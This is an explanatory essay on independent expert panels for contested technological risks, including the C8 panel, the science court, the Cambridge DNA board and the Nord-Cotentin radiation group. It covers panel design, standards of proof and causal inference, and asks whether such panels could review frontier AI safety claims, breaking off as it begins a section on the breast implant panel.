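# Independent Expert Panels for Contested Technological Risks, and Whether They Can Review Frontier AI

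## What an independent expert panel is and how one comes to be convened

An independent expert panel is a small group of recognised specialists, outside the control of the disputing parties, who answer a defined factual question about a risk. Such panels have judged whether a chemical in drinking water causes disease and how offshore oil work affects a population of whales. They are usually convened after a company's scientists have given reassurances, its critics' scientists have disputed them, and officials either cannot tell who is right or can tell but are not believed.

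Suppose there is a dispute in which people living below a factory think its waste water gives them cancer, and the company denies it. The convener, which may be a court, a lender, a government or the two sides acting jointly, sets up the panel and writes its terms. These include the charge, which is the question the panel must answer, with its limits. A charge could be "Does this chemical cause kidney cancer in people who drank it at these levels?" but not "Is the factory bad for the town?", because no amount of data could settle that. The members then work from evidence, which may come from the company's files, published research or studies they commission. They judge it against a standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be before they report that a harm or risk exists) and issue a finding. The remedy is whatever follows from the finding, which may be medical monitoring, compensation,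 operating limits, a halt or sometimes nothing. Members normally control only the finding. Other people set the question and act on the answer, so a panel can do careful work and still achieve very little.

Unlike an independent expert panel, a regulator has standing legal power to license, inspect and punish. In a trial with rival expert witnesses, each side pays its own scientists, and a judge or jury who may have no scientific training chooses between them. A permanent advisory committee takes whatever questions its parent agency sends and often advises on policy as well as fact. A citizens' jury consists of ordinary residents, who listen to experts and then decide without them. Real bodies do not always fit one category, and two of the most instructive cases below are borderline.

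### How panels begin

Some panels begin as a term in a lawsuit settlement. Residents of the Ohio Valley and the chemical company DuPont, for example, agreed to let three epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, decide which diseases had a probable link to a chemical in the local water. Other panels begin as a lender's condition. Banks considering loans for oil and gas projects off the Russian island of Sakhalin wanted independent scientific advice on the gray whales feeding there, which led to the Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel. A government may also convene a panel in response to local protest, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1976 to review genetic research.

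Occasionally a panel exists before the dispute arises. The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993 for people who believe that a project the Bank finances has harmed them or is likely to. Any two or more affected people can file a complaint, according to the World Bank's *The Inspection Panel*. By the Panel's own account, its three members each serve a single five-year term, report directly to the board rather than to management, and hire outside specialists for their investigations. The World Bank's *2025 Accountability Resolution* (2025) bars them from working for the World Bank Group afterwards. By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries.

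They assess the alleged harm and establish whether the Bank followed its own policies, so those policies limit what they can find. A case from a sister body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, shows how much this limit can affect the outcome. The Ombudsman handles complaints about the Bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC). Its investigators found that the IFC had failed to assess the risks to vulnerable borrowers when it invested in Cambodian microfinance lenders. IFC management replied that its safeguards covered how borrowers used their loans, and that other principles governed how they received and repaid them. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) recounts that the IFC's board declared in June 2026 that no breach of policy had occurred, though it approved a plan to help the complainants.

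That same month, the boards of the World Bank Group approved a merger of the Inspection Panel with the Group's other complaint bodies (World Bank, 2026). A single director general will lead the new mechanism, according to the Inspection Panel's *News & Visuals*. A few weeks earlier, Danny Bradlow and David Hunter, two legal academics who helped found the Panel, had argued against relying on one person in The Conversation's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* (2026). They believe that three members who must reach agreement write better and more credible reports than a lone head, and are better at withstanding pressure from management. The Bretton Woods Project reported in *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) that civil society groups remained worried about independence after the vote. In October the Bank was still writing the policy that will govern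 the merged body.

In all these cases, somebody had leverage over a party that might have preferred no panel. The leverage came from a pending lawsuit, a loan, a city's legal powers, or a rule the Bank's board had imposed on its own staff. The most ambitious plan for expert panels ever put to the United States government lacked such leverage.

### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who headed an industrial research laboratory, published the plan in the journal *Science* in 1967 under the name "Institution for Scientific Judgment". *Science Court* (Jurs 2010) gives the fullest history of it. Kantrowitz argued that governments increasingly faced "mixed decisions", part science and part politics or morals, and had to make them before scientists agreed. He distrusted the usual source of advice, the scientific advisory committee, because its members often came with their minds made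 up and seldom had to account for themselves in public. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, have different people serve as judges and advocates, and publish the result. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a corps of distinguished people who would devote themselves to judging.

In 1976 the Ford administration gave him a task force, which turned the idea into a procedure. Groups with a stake in an issue would apply to argue a side, and the court would choose among them much as a government agency chooses contractors. The advocates would list the factual statements their cases rested on, and any statement the other side accepted would go straight into the result. They would argue the remaining statements, with cross-examination, before judges from neighbouring fields of science, who knew enough to follow but had less reason to hold a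 prior opinion. The judges would rule on each contested statement or report that there were not yet grounds for a ruling.

The scientific judges would not comment on policy. Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, had explained the distinction with an example from nuclear power, which he quotes in his memoir of the affair, *The Science Court* (Mazur 1993). The judges might decide whether a given dose of radiation could cause a given number of cancers in a population, but they had no special wisdom about how many cancers a society should accept in return for its electricity.

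A journalist coined the nickname "science court" in a mocking article, and it stuck. About 250 people attended a meeting on the proposal in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial run. After Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, the new White House had other priorities and the plan for a federal test faded. The one serious attempt left was in Minnesota, where the governor suggested a science court to settle a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line in the west of the state. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but the parties never agreed on procedures, and the attempt had failed by the spring of 1978.

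Kantrowitz later blamed politicians and scientists for praising the idea but refusing to help build an institution they might be unable to control. Mazur's explanation is more specific. In the small trials that he and Kantrowitz ran at universities, the side that was losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded because a hearing could only weaken its position. A mediator in Minnesota could ask both sides to take part but could not force either to do so.

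Meanwhile, critics had attacked the court. Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could find judges without a predisposition, and warned that readers would take the rulings as more definitive than the judges intended. Richard Talbott thought the rules would exclude everyone competent, because people who understand a technical dispute have usually formed a firm view of it. Others feared a scientific authority that would silence dissent. But the objection that did the most lasting damage was to the separation of facts from values. According to Jurs, Barry Casper argued that someone must first choose which questions are significant, and that this choice generally depends on political and value judgments. Casper added that the separation would be undesirable even if it were possible, because facts matter to people only through the moral and political considerations around them. A 1993 US government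 report on regulation used a version of this argument, dismissing the science court largely on the ground that defining the problem is often subjective and political. Kantrowitz (1995) quotes the report with some bitterness in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, and replies that people can separate the two better if they try, and that officials who profess doubt do not wish to try.

At Syracuse University, Mazur asked two scientists who believed that the fields around power lines were hazardous to list their factual claims, and sent the list to their opponents. The opponents called the claims vague and untestable. The two scientists revised them, and the opponents found most of the revision much better. The two sides had testified at the same hearings for three years without ever comparing their positions directly. In this and similar exercises, the adversaries disagreed about less than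 anyone had supposed, and existing data could not resolve the disagreements that remained. Mazur concluded that the court could do without its judges, since they would mostly have to report that nobody knew.

These were seminar exercises with no practical consequences, and Mazur stopped the power-line trial before any judging began. They do show that people can isolate a factual question once they have settled on a topic, but they don't answer Casper's point, which was about who picks the topic. Whether chemicals from the Love Canal waste dump made the neighbours ill is a factual question, but choosing to ask about illness, and to leave out ruined house prices or who knew what, is a judgment about what matters. Values enter a panel's work mainly through its charge, and members who keep strictly to the facts will still be working within the convener's choices. The political theorist Zeynep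 Pamuk, interviewed in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), has revived the idea of the science court while rejecting Kantrowitz's strict division.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

While Kantrowitz's task force was at work in 1976, the city of Cambridge faced the same difficulty and responded in nearly the opposite way. Harvard planned to refit a laboratory for research at containment level P3, the second strictest of four. The research would include recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Some of the university's own biologists objected, and Nobel laureates took opposite sides. At public hearings, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who detested Harvard, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Councillors asked the scientists whether the risk was zero, and the scientists'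 answers, given in probabilities, were poorly received, according to an anniversary account in Cambridge Day (2026).

Vellucci's theatrics served a legal purpose. Scheffler explains in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that by treating the research as a matter of municipal public health, the council could draw on the old powers of Massachusetts towns to remove nuisances and causes of sickness. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments (levels P3 and P4) and decided to set up a review board, according to Science for the People's report from that year, *Current Opinion*.

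The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members, and he explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought that on a board of supporters, opponents and neutrals, the two sides would compete to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. (Talbott made much the same complaint about the science court.) So Sullivan appointed residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a public health nurse. The members knew more about medicine than is commonly said. The city's health commissioner was the chair and another member was a physician certified in infectious diseases, though none of the members did biological research.

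The board was asked to consider whether recombinant DNA work at level P3 might harm public health in the city. Its members could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency that funds most American biomedical research. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the controversy, both told the newspaper that the board's work had impressed them.

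The council wrote the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use weakened host organisms unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Institutions had to train their staff, test their strains for purity and drug resistance, and report unusual illnesses among laboratory workers. The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiments and set up a permanent biohazards committee. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

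Eight other cities and two states passed similar laws. Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and about 130 companies there now hold permits. The historian Robin Scheffler argues in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) that the rules helped, because banks lending for laboratory buildings wanted to know what the law would be in ten years. That is plausible, but firms also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so it is hard to say how much the ordinance contributed. The technique has caused no known public health crisis, but this may be because the research was safer than people feared, rather than because the rules prevented one.

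The board added little to the science. Its rules stayed close to the federal ones, and its members depended on the experts who testified. But people in Cambridge now accepted the answer, including a mayor who had wanted the opposite. The board had also ignored Kantrowitz's line between estimating a risk and deciding how much of it to tolerate. Finding the research "safe enough to proceed, on these conditions" involved both, and residents had a better claim to decide what to tolerate than a panel of physicists would have had. An expert panel that tries to make that decision needs some other source of authority.

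### Why the question arises for AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks. In capability tests, developers give the model tasks that require such an ability, for example breaking into a mock computer network, and see how far it gets. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report is a developer's published account of the risks of its models and why it judges those risks acceptable.

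A frontier AI developer usually runs many of the tests, writes the safety case and the risk report, and holds the evidence behind them. Outsiders who doubt the conclusions often cannot check them, and governments may lack the staff or access to do so for them. Some people who know of similar arrangements in the history of chemicals and dams ask whether an expert panel could review AI as panels have reviewed risks in other fields. The comparison is imperfect. Much of the feared harm has not happened, so panel members, like the Cambridge board, would often have to estimate a danger in advance, without records of people already harmed. They would also have to work faster than the Cambridge board, which spent four months on one class of experiment, because a developer may well replace the model under review in that time.

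## Choosing the members and keeping them independent

Critics of the science court doubted that anyone could find judges without preconceived views, and Cambridge's city manager gave up looking for such people. Most conveners still need specialists, and how they choose them affects which biases the panel has.

The opposing parties can choose the members together, as DuPont and the residents of the Ohio Valley did for the C8 Science Panel. Typically each side proposes names and strikes out the other's until a few remain that both accept. Neither side can then fill the panel with its allies, and the loser will find it awkward to attack people it approved. But one side will probably strike out any scientist who has published a firm opinion on the question, so the method favours people who have never worked on it. People outside the agreement also have no say, and a side that loses nothing by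 waiting can stall by refusing every name.

In commercial arbitration, each side often names one member, and those two agree on a chair. Each side then has a member who understands its case and will object if the others skip part of it. However, these members may behave as advocates. If they always back the side that named them, their votes cancel out and the chair decides alone.

Letting an academy or an international organisation choose the members takes the choice away from both parties, but the appointing body has its own interests. At the World Health Organization (WHO), an assistant director-general selects the members of expert advisory panels and consults the relevant national authorities before appointing anyone for the first time. A government that disliked a scientist's earlier findings could use that consultation to object.

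A convener can also appoint known opponents to the same panel. They will challenge assumptions that like-minded specialists would leave alone, but they may bargain over the science or fail to agree on a finding.

### IUCN's rules

Once a panel has started work, a party that dislikes its direction can still put pressure on it through money, access to data, the wording of the charge or the editing of the report. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include states and campaign groups, convened the Sakhalin whale panel and several others, and later wrote down its rules for independent scientific and technical panels (IUCN 2014). They are written for cases where a company or government has asked for the advice and will normally pay for it.

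The paying party has no part in the initial choice of members. IUCN advertises the post of chair and invites nominations. Its director general, the head of the relevant IUCN scientific commission and a senior member of staff choose the chair. The chair and the director general then select the other members, and IUCN publishes their names and biographies.

IUCN requires candidates to declare any past professional association that they or their employers have had with the paying party, and its director general decides whether it matters. A ban on all past ties would be simpler, but in a small field it could remove most of the people who know the subject. The United Nations faces the same difficulty with its scientific panel on AI. IUCN has a stricter rule for chairs, under which neither the chair nor the chair's organisation may take further work from the paying party on the panel's subject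 while the panel lasts. The whale panel applied a broader ban to all its members, according to PANORAMA's *Science-based evidence steers industry action on whale conservation*. They could not have research funding from, or any other contract with, Sakhalin Energy, the company they advised, or any other company operating on the Sakhalin shelf.

The company's money passes through IUCN, which pays every member the same daily fee and the chair slightly more. The company therefore cannot reward a friendly member or delay payment to a hostile one. It could still leave the whole panel short of money, so the rules recommend a contingency budget and, if possible, a second source of funds.

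IUCN's secretariat runs the meetings, contracts and accounts, and acts as a "firewall" between the panel and the company. *Learning for the Future* (Halle, 2009), a consultant's review of how IUCN managed its first Sakhalin panel, recommends another barrier inside IUCN, between staff who run the process and staff who work on the substance of the controversy. Halle also found that IUCN kept its protective habits for too long, still giving campaign groups too little chance to debate the findings with the company and the scientists after the panel had reported.

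The paying party keeps most of its influence through the panel's terms of reference, which it negotiates with IUCN. If new evidence shows that the panel needs another kind of specialist, the chair can add one only if the company agrees to change the mandate. The first Sakhalin panel assumed that somebody would almost certainly extract the oil and gas, and asked whether this could be made safe enough for the whales. Several campaign groups thought that the danger to the whales ruled out extraction altogether. Halle calls their opinion worthy of respect but incompatible with the process. This is an example of Casper's objection to the science court. No conflict-of-interest rule would have helped, because even entirely independent members would have had no way to consider the campaigners' main point.

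The right to publish is better protected. A company may demand confidentiality for the data it provides but not for the panel's conclusions, which IUCN posts unaltered. The company should then respond in public and explain any decision not to follow the panel's advice. If a company dislikes these terms, IUCN is supposed to tell it not to go ahead with a panel. IUCN also offers ordinary consultancy missions, in which the client may keep some editorial influence. The whale panel used its freedom a few times to issue public statements of concern.

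These rules protect a panel from the company better than they protect it from IUCN. IUCN's director general can dissolve a panel if it has lost its independence, but also if outside events pose a major risk to IUCN. Halle considered IUCN's existing relationship with Shell, then the parent of Sakhalin Energy, a considerable strength because it gave IUCN leverage over Sakhalin Energy. A campaigner could reasonably find the same relationship suspicious.

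### The Nord-Cotentin group

France tried a very different approach in 1997. The La Hague plant, on the Cotentin peninsula in Normandy, reprocesses spent nuclear fuel and discharges some radioactive material into the sea and the air. The epidemiologist Jean-François Viel had counted four cases of leukaemia among people under 25 in the surrounding canton, Beaumont-Hague, between 1978 and 1992, where about 1.4 would be expected. In January 1997, Viel and a colleague published a second study, which linked the disease to habits such as spending time on the beach and eating local seafood. A local newspaper ran the headline "Absurd!". According to WISE (2001), an anti-nuclear news service, mothers in the region formed a collective called Les Mères en Colère (The Angry Mothers) on the day the study came out, to demand better information.

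A first expert commission worked on the question for six months amid bitter internal conflict. The ministers of health and the environment then turned to Annie Sugier, director of protection at the state's nuclear safety institute, the IPSN. Their letters appear in La Documentation française's *Note méthodologique sur l'impact des rejets de l'usine de retraitement*. Sugier's group was to list the radioactive discharges from the area's nuclear sites, review environmental measurements, work out the doses people had received and estimate the resulting risk.

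The ministers had told Sugier to keep the group's original membership, mostly experts from state bodies and the nuclear operators. Sugier asked the ministers to admit campaign groups and foreign experts as well. The operators objected but gave way once the ministers had approved, Sugier's institute told Remy and Estades for their sociological study of the group, *Déconfiner l'expertise sur les faibles doses de rayonnements ionisants* (2006).

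Around 50 people took part, and four specialised groups did most of the detailed work. The 1998 list of the plenary group has 23 members. Seven worked for the operators and nine for French public bodies, six of them at Sugier's own institute. Three came from radiation agencies in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. The other four came from the campaign groups ACRO and CRII-RAD and from the plant's local information commission. Hardly any of the 23 were independent by IUCN's standards, and the group only just fits the definition of an independent panel. SFRP's *Présentation des travaux du Groupe Radioécologie Nord-Cotentin (GRNC)* (2002), a set of slides from a radiation protection conference, lists the working rules that served as the group's safeguard. Members shared all information and kept nothing confidential. They did not have to reach consensus, but they had to spell out their disagreements.

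The operators had to hand over their figures so that the group could redo the calculations. COGEMA, the company that ran the La Hague plant, supplied a list of the radioactive substances it released, and the group added 39, for a total of 75. The additions barely changed the total radioactivity. COGEMA's figures were too low for some substances and too high for others. Its measurements of krypton-85, a gas, were consistently below the amount that the fuel must have contained, so the group used the calculated amount. For strontium-89, COGEMA had multiplied the volume discharged by the smallest concentration its instruments could detect, although the true concentration was far lower.

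A member from ACRO pointed out that local people spread seaweed on their land as fertiliser. Seaweed concentrates radioactive substances, so this could carry them from the sea into food. The specialists thought this was an old habit that no longer mattered, until a survey commissioned by COGEMA found that 12% of people in the area still did it. The group then added seaweed to the model. The survey supported the industry's side in a later argument, when campaigners objected to using data from the whole Cherbourg district, including the town, to describe the diet of villagers near the plant. The sample close to the plant was tiny and included only one person with a baby, and when the members compared town and country in detail they found little difference. A member from the electricity company EDF said the campaigners' representative admitted being very surprised.

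To estimate how many leukaemia cases the discharges would have caused, the group modelled how each substance spread through air, sea, soil and food, and checked the results against about 500,000 measurements taken over the years by operators, public bodies and others. It combined the modelled concentrations with what people ate and how they spent their time to estimate the dose to the bone marrow, where leukaemia starts. It then used an internationally accepted risk model to convert the dose into an expected number of cases. Rommens, Laurier and colleagues give the results in *Estimation of the Risk of Radiation-induced Leukaemia among Young People* for the 6,656 young people who had lived in the canton between 1978 and 1996. Radiation of every kind would have caused about 0.83 cases of leukaemia, mostly through natural and medical exposure. The local nuclear sites, including two accidents,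 accounted for 0.0014 of a case.

Over the same period, doctors had diagnosed four cases, two more than epidemiologists expected. To explain the two extra cases, the discharges would have to be more than a thousand times as harmful as the group had calculated. The group's July 1999 report concluded that the discharges were unlikely to be the explanation.

Some members refused to endorse that conclusion because the estimate was an average and nobody had yet worked out how far off it might be. COGEMA's *Work by the Radioecology Group of the Nord-Cotentin Region* (1999), a press release issued that week, left out their reservations. It also misreported 0.0014 cases as a percentage of cases.

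The ministers commissioned a second round of work, partly to supply the missing margins of error. *Mises à jour de données scientifiques suite aux recommandations du groupe radioécologie* (Germain, Herbelet and colleagues, 2004) describes how the group varied 214 of the quantities behind its estimate of 0.0009 of a case from routine discharges. One method gave a range of 0.001 to 0.0024, so the original figure had been slightly too low. Another gave 0.0004 to 0.0045. Even a deliberately unrealistic calculation, which assumed that everyone had the most extreme habits, gave only 0.027.

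The campaign groups' experts broadly approved of the method but again declined to endorse the conclusion. ACRO would not vouch for the risk figure, mainly because the group had varied almost everything except the coefficients that convert radioactivity into dose and dose into leukaemia. The group had taken those from international bodies and treated them as settled.

The objection was sound in principle, since a margin of error that leaves out a major source of error is too narrow. But an error in the coefficients could support a link with the plant only if it applied almost entirely to the substances the nuclear sites released. If the coefficients understated the danger of all radiation a thousandfold, natural radiation alone would have given leukaemia to hundreds of young people in the canton.

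Britain had faced the same problem near its own reprocessing plant at Sellafield, and in 1985 it set up a standing committee, COMARE, to advise on radiation and health. According to the SFRP slides, COMARE consists of university experts and works by consensus, whereas the French group consisted of interested parties and recorded their differences. A minister would probably find COMARE's single answer easier to use, but a resident who distrusted the industry could learn from the French reports where the industry's critics agreed with it and where they did not. In 2005 France created a committee to plan for the aftermath of nuclear accidents and, drawing on the Nord-Cotentin group's experience, gave it a mixed membership, according to Reuter and Rivière (2025).

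The extra cases remain unexplained. A follow-up study published in 2001 found three leukaemia cases among children aged five to nine in the canton, where 0.47 would be expected, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. One rival explanation is that leukaemia can be a rare response to a common infection, which would spread when many newcomers arrive in an isolated area. *Population mixing and leukaemia in young people around the La Hague nuclear waste reprocessing plant* notes such an influx into Nord-Cotentin between 1978 and 1992.

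### Panel size and shared error

The C8 panel had three members and the Nord-Cotentin group about fifty. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how the number of voters affects the chance that the majority is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each member, working independently, picks the right one 70% of the time. The probability that all three members of a panel are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time, compared with 87% for a panel of seven and more than 99% for a panel of 51.

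Majority voting improves a panel's accuracy only if members are right more often than not. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of a seven-member panel is right just 29% of the time, and adding members lowers that further. The benefit also disappears if members copy one another or always side with the party that named them. When three members are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them always vote for the opposing parties that named them, the chair decides every case, and the panel is right only 70% of the time.

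More often, though, experts agree on a wrong answer because they all relied on the same bad information. Suppose there is a 20% chance that flawed data lead every panel member to the same wrong answer, and that the members otherwise do as well as before. The majority's accuracy is then 0.8 times the earlier figure, so it cannot exceed 80%, however large the panel.

| Members | No shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw | 20% chance of a shared flaw |
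|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% | 56% |
| 3 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| 7 | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| 51 | over 99% | 90% | 80% |

With a 20% chance of a shared flaw, expanding a panel from three members to seven raises its accuracy from 63% to 70%. Keeping three members and halving that chance raises it to 71%. A convener who can afford four more experts might do better to spend the money on a separate set of measurements. Nobody knows the percentages for a real panel, and real members talk to each other, which can correct mistakes as well as spread them. But a panel that gets all its evidence from one company will be limited by that evidence, however many members it has.

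In the Nord-Cotentin group, the one person who knew about the seaweed probably added more than a seventh member from the IPSN would have. Including opponents helped because they had different information and did not trust COGEMA's list. But opponents can still share an error. Everyone's calculations used the same international coefficients, so the campaign groups' complaint about them was serious. Nearly all the first-round members were also radiation specialists, and they had been asked to study radiation. They could say how little of the leukaemia radiation explained, but they were badly placed to find another cause. For the second round, the group recruited specialists in chemicals, who looked for leukaemia-causing substances in the plants' discharges and found no demonstrated effect. Testing the infection theory required epidemiologists who studied where families had moved from.

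In October 2000, one of the founders of Les Mères en Colère and a Swiss member of the group organised a week of new measurements in the area by mobile laboratories from several European countries. The scientists lodged with local families and tested their gardens in return. Residents also chose some of the sampling sites. The scientists' technical report described the results as fairly reassuring and recommended continued monitoring.

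## How a panel turns evidence into a finding

A panel can reach opposite findings from the same evidence, depending on the question in its charge. Suppose a panel's members have read every study of an industrial solvent and think there is a 70% chance that it causes kidney disease. They must answer yes if they are asked whether a link is more likely than not, but they will probably answer no if they are asked whether scientists have established a link, because scientists normally want to be much surer than that.

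"More likely than not" is the usual standard in civil lawsuits, and the C8 Science Panel's "probable link" was a standard of this kind. Under this standard, blaming a harmless chemical and clearing a harmful one are equally bad mistakes. Scientists require stronger evidence before announcing an effect, because a false discovery can waste years of other people's work. A missed discovery can wait for a better study, though people drinking contaminated water may not be able to. A convener who tells a panel to use normal scientific standards has decided, perhaps without noticing, that clearing a harmful product is a lesser mistake than blaming a harmless one.

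Panel members can grade the evidence instead of answering yes or no. *Wind Turbine Health Impact Study* (Ellenbogen, Grace and colleagues, 2012), a review for the state of Massachusetts, found "sufficient" evidence that ice falling from the blades can hurt people, but only "limited" evidence that turbine noise disrupts sleep. It found "insufficient" evidence to tell whether the noise annoys people independently of the sight of the turbines. Officials learn more from grades than from a verdict, but somebody still has to decide whether "limited" evidence is enough to act on.

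The charge also needs to specify whether the panel should classify a hazard or assess a risk. To classify a hazard, the panel decides whether something can ever cause harm, while to assess a risk, it estimates how likely harm is at a particular exposure. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies hazards. It puts processed meat and tobacco smoke both in its top group because the evidence that each can cause cancer is convincing, even though smoking is far more dangerous.

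The Massachusetts panel found a similar contrast in experiments on infrasound, which is sound below the normal range of human hearing. Rats briefly exposed to it at 130 decibels had short-lived chemical changes in their heart and brain cells, so infrasound may well be a hazard. But that was over 35 decibels above anything researchers had measured near modern turbines. Because decibels are logarithmic, the rats' exposure was more than 3,000 times as intense, and the experiments are very little help in judging the risk to neighbours. At La Hague, likewise, everyone accepted that radiation can cause leukaemia, and the Nord-Cotentin group set out to estimate how many cases the plant could have caused.

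### From a population to one person

A panel may conclude that a chemical causes a disease without knowing whether it caused any particular patient's illness. Doctors usually have no test for that. Courts and insurers still have to decide individual claims, so they often use the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of disease in exposed people divided by the rate in similar unexposed people.

Imagine 10,000 unexposed people, of whom 10 develop the disease, and 10,000 exposed people, of whom 30 do. The RR is 3. Without the exposure, about 10 people in the second group would have fallen ill anyway, so the exposure accounts for the other 20. If we pick one of the 30 patients at random, the chance of picking one of these extra cases is 20/30, or 67%. More generally, if the unexposed group has *n* cases, an exposed group of the same size has RR × *n*, of which (RR × *n*) − *n* are extra. Dividing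 the extra cases by the total removes *n*:

Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

| RR | Cases among the unexposed | Cases among the exposed | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

The probability passes 50% only when the RR passes 2. Many courts have therefore adopted a "doubling" rule, under which a claimant who relies on population studies must show that the exposure more than doubles the risk. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a 1982 ruling that an RR above 2 was enough to meet the burden of proof for a claimant who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, after a swine flu vaccination. Insurers in some countries use the same rule for cancers that may come from work, according to *Methods to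 recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population*.

The rule applies "more likely than not" to the cause of one person's illness, whereas a panel usually applies it to whether a link exists, so the two can give different answers. If a panel is nearly certain that a chemical raises the rate of a disease by 20%, it should report a link under almost any standard, yet the formula gives each exposed patient only a 17% probability of causation.

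A lower legal threshold can reverse the result of a claim. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* (Ellenberg, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 58-year-old construction worker who has lung cancer after years of breathing silica dust. The formula gives 44% for the assumed RR of about 1.8, and the paper attributes about 45% of the causation to the dust and the rest to smoking. The claim fails if the law requires more than 50%, but the worker may receive partial compensation if the law requires only a "substantial contribution" of at least 20%.

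Epidemiologists have long objected to the formula itself. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, called its unqualified use one of the most common errors that expert witnesses make, and complained that the error had entered precedents and legislation. The formula counts only the extra cases. But the chemical may also have caused illness in some of the 10 exposed people who would have fallen ill anyway, by acting before the other cause could. The formula misses these cases because they don't add to the total.

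*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an extreme example with two exposed people, each of whom has an unexposed twin. The exposure kills one of them early in the study. That person's twin dies of another cause later in the study, and both twins in the other pair survive. Each group has one death among two people, so the ratio of the risks is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though the exposure caused the only death in the exposed group.

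Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, concludes that (RR − 1)/RR is the minimum probability that the exposure caused the claimant's illness, provided the exposure is what raises the rate and the claimant is typical of the people in the studies. An RR of 3 means a probability of at least 67%, so the claimant should win. An RR of 1.5 means at least 33%, and the true figure could be 40% or 80%. The doubling rule is therefore sound when it helps a claimant, but an RR below 2 cannot by itself show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause.

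The legal blog Schachtman Law defends the rule by pointing out that claimants carry the burden of proof and can produce studies if they think timing or a vulnerable subgroup makes a difference. This is a reasonable answer for a court, which has to decide for one side, although appeals courts rejected "doubling dose" reasoning in litigation over radiation from the Three Mile Island and Hanford nuclear sites. A panel doesn't have to choose a side, so it can report "at least 33%" and explain why the figure might be higher.

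### When studies find nothing

Suppose a disease normally affects one person in 1,000 during the period of a study, and a chemical doubles this. Researchers who follow 1,000 exposed people should expect one case if the chemical is harmless and two if it is not. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce at least that many cases less than 5% of the time. Here that takes four cases, and even with the doubled risk, a group of this size will have four or more only 14% of the time. About six such studies in seven would therefore miss the effect. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Following 10,000 exposed people instead of 1,000 would raise the power to about 84%.

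A panel that counts "negative" studies without checking their statistical power can therefore reassure people with almost no evidence. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* warns that the absence of a significant association often does not rule out even a strong one, and recommends that researchers always report a range of plausible values. If the range for the relative risk runs from 0.9 to 1.1, the study is decent evidence that the chemical does little or no harm. If it runs from 0.3 to 6, the study is nearly useless. A press officer could truthfully describe either result as "no evidence of harm", even though only the narrow range is evidence that the chemical is not harmful. The same distinction matters when an AI model fails every attempt at a dangerous task.

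Poor data can hide an effect even in a large study. If researchers make random mistakes about who was exposed or who was ill, the two groups look more alike than they are and the relative risk usually moves towards 1, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for American judges. Other mistakes exaggerate an effect. For instance, mothers of babies with birth defects may remember a slight fever in pregnancy that other mothers have forgotten. A panel that finds a study weak therefore also has to work out which way its errors probably push the result.

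### The breast implant panel

In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants. Many said that the silicone had given them connective tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, handled the pretrial stage of what became about 27,000 cases, and he appointed a panel of experts. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), a study for the federal courts' research centre, gives a detailed history of the panel.

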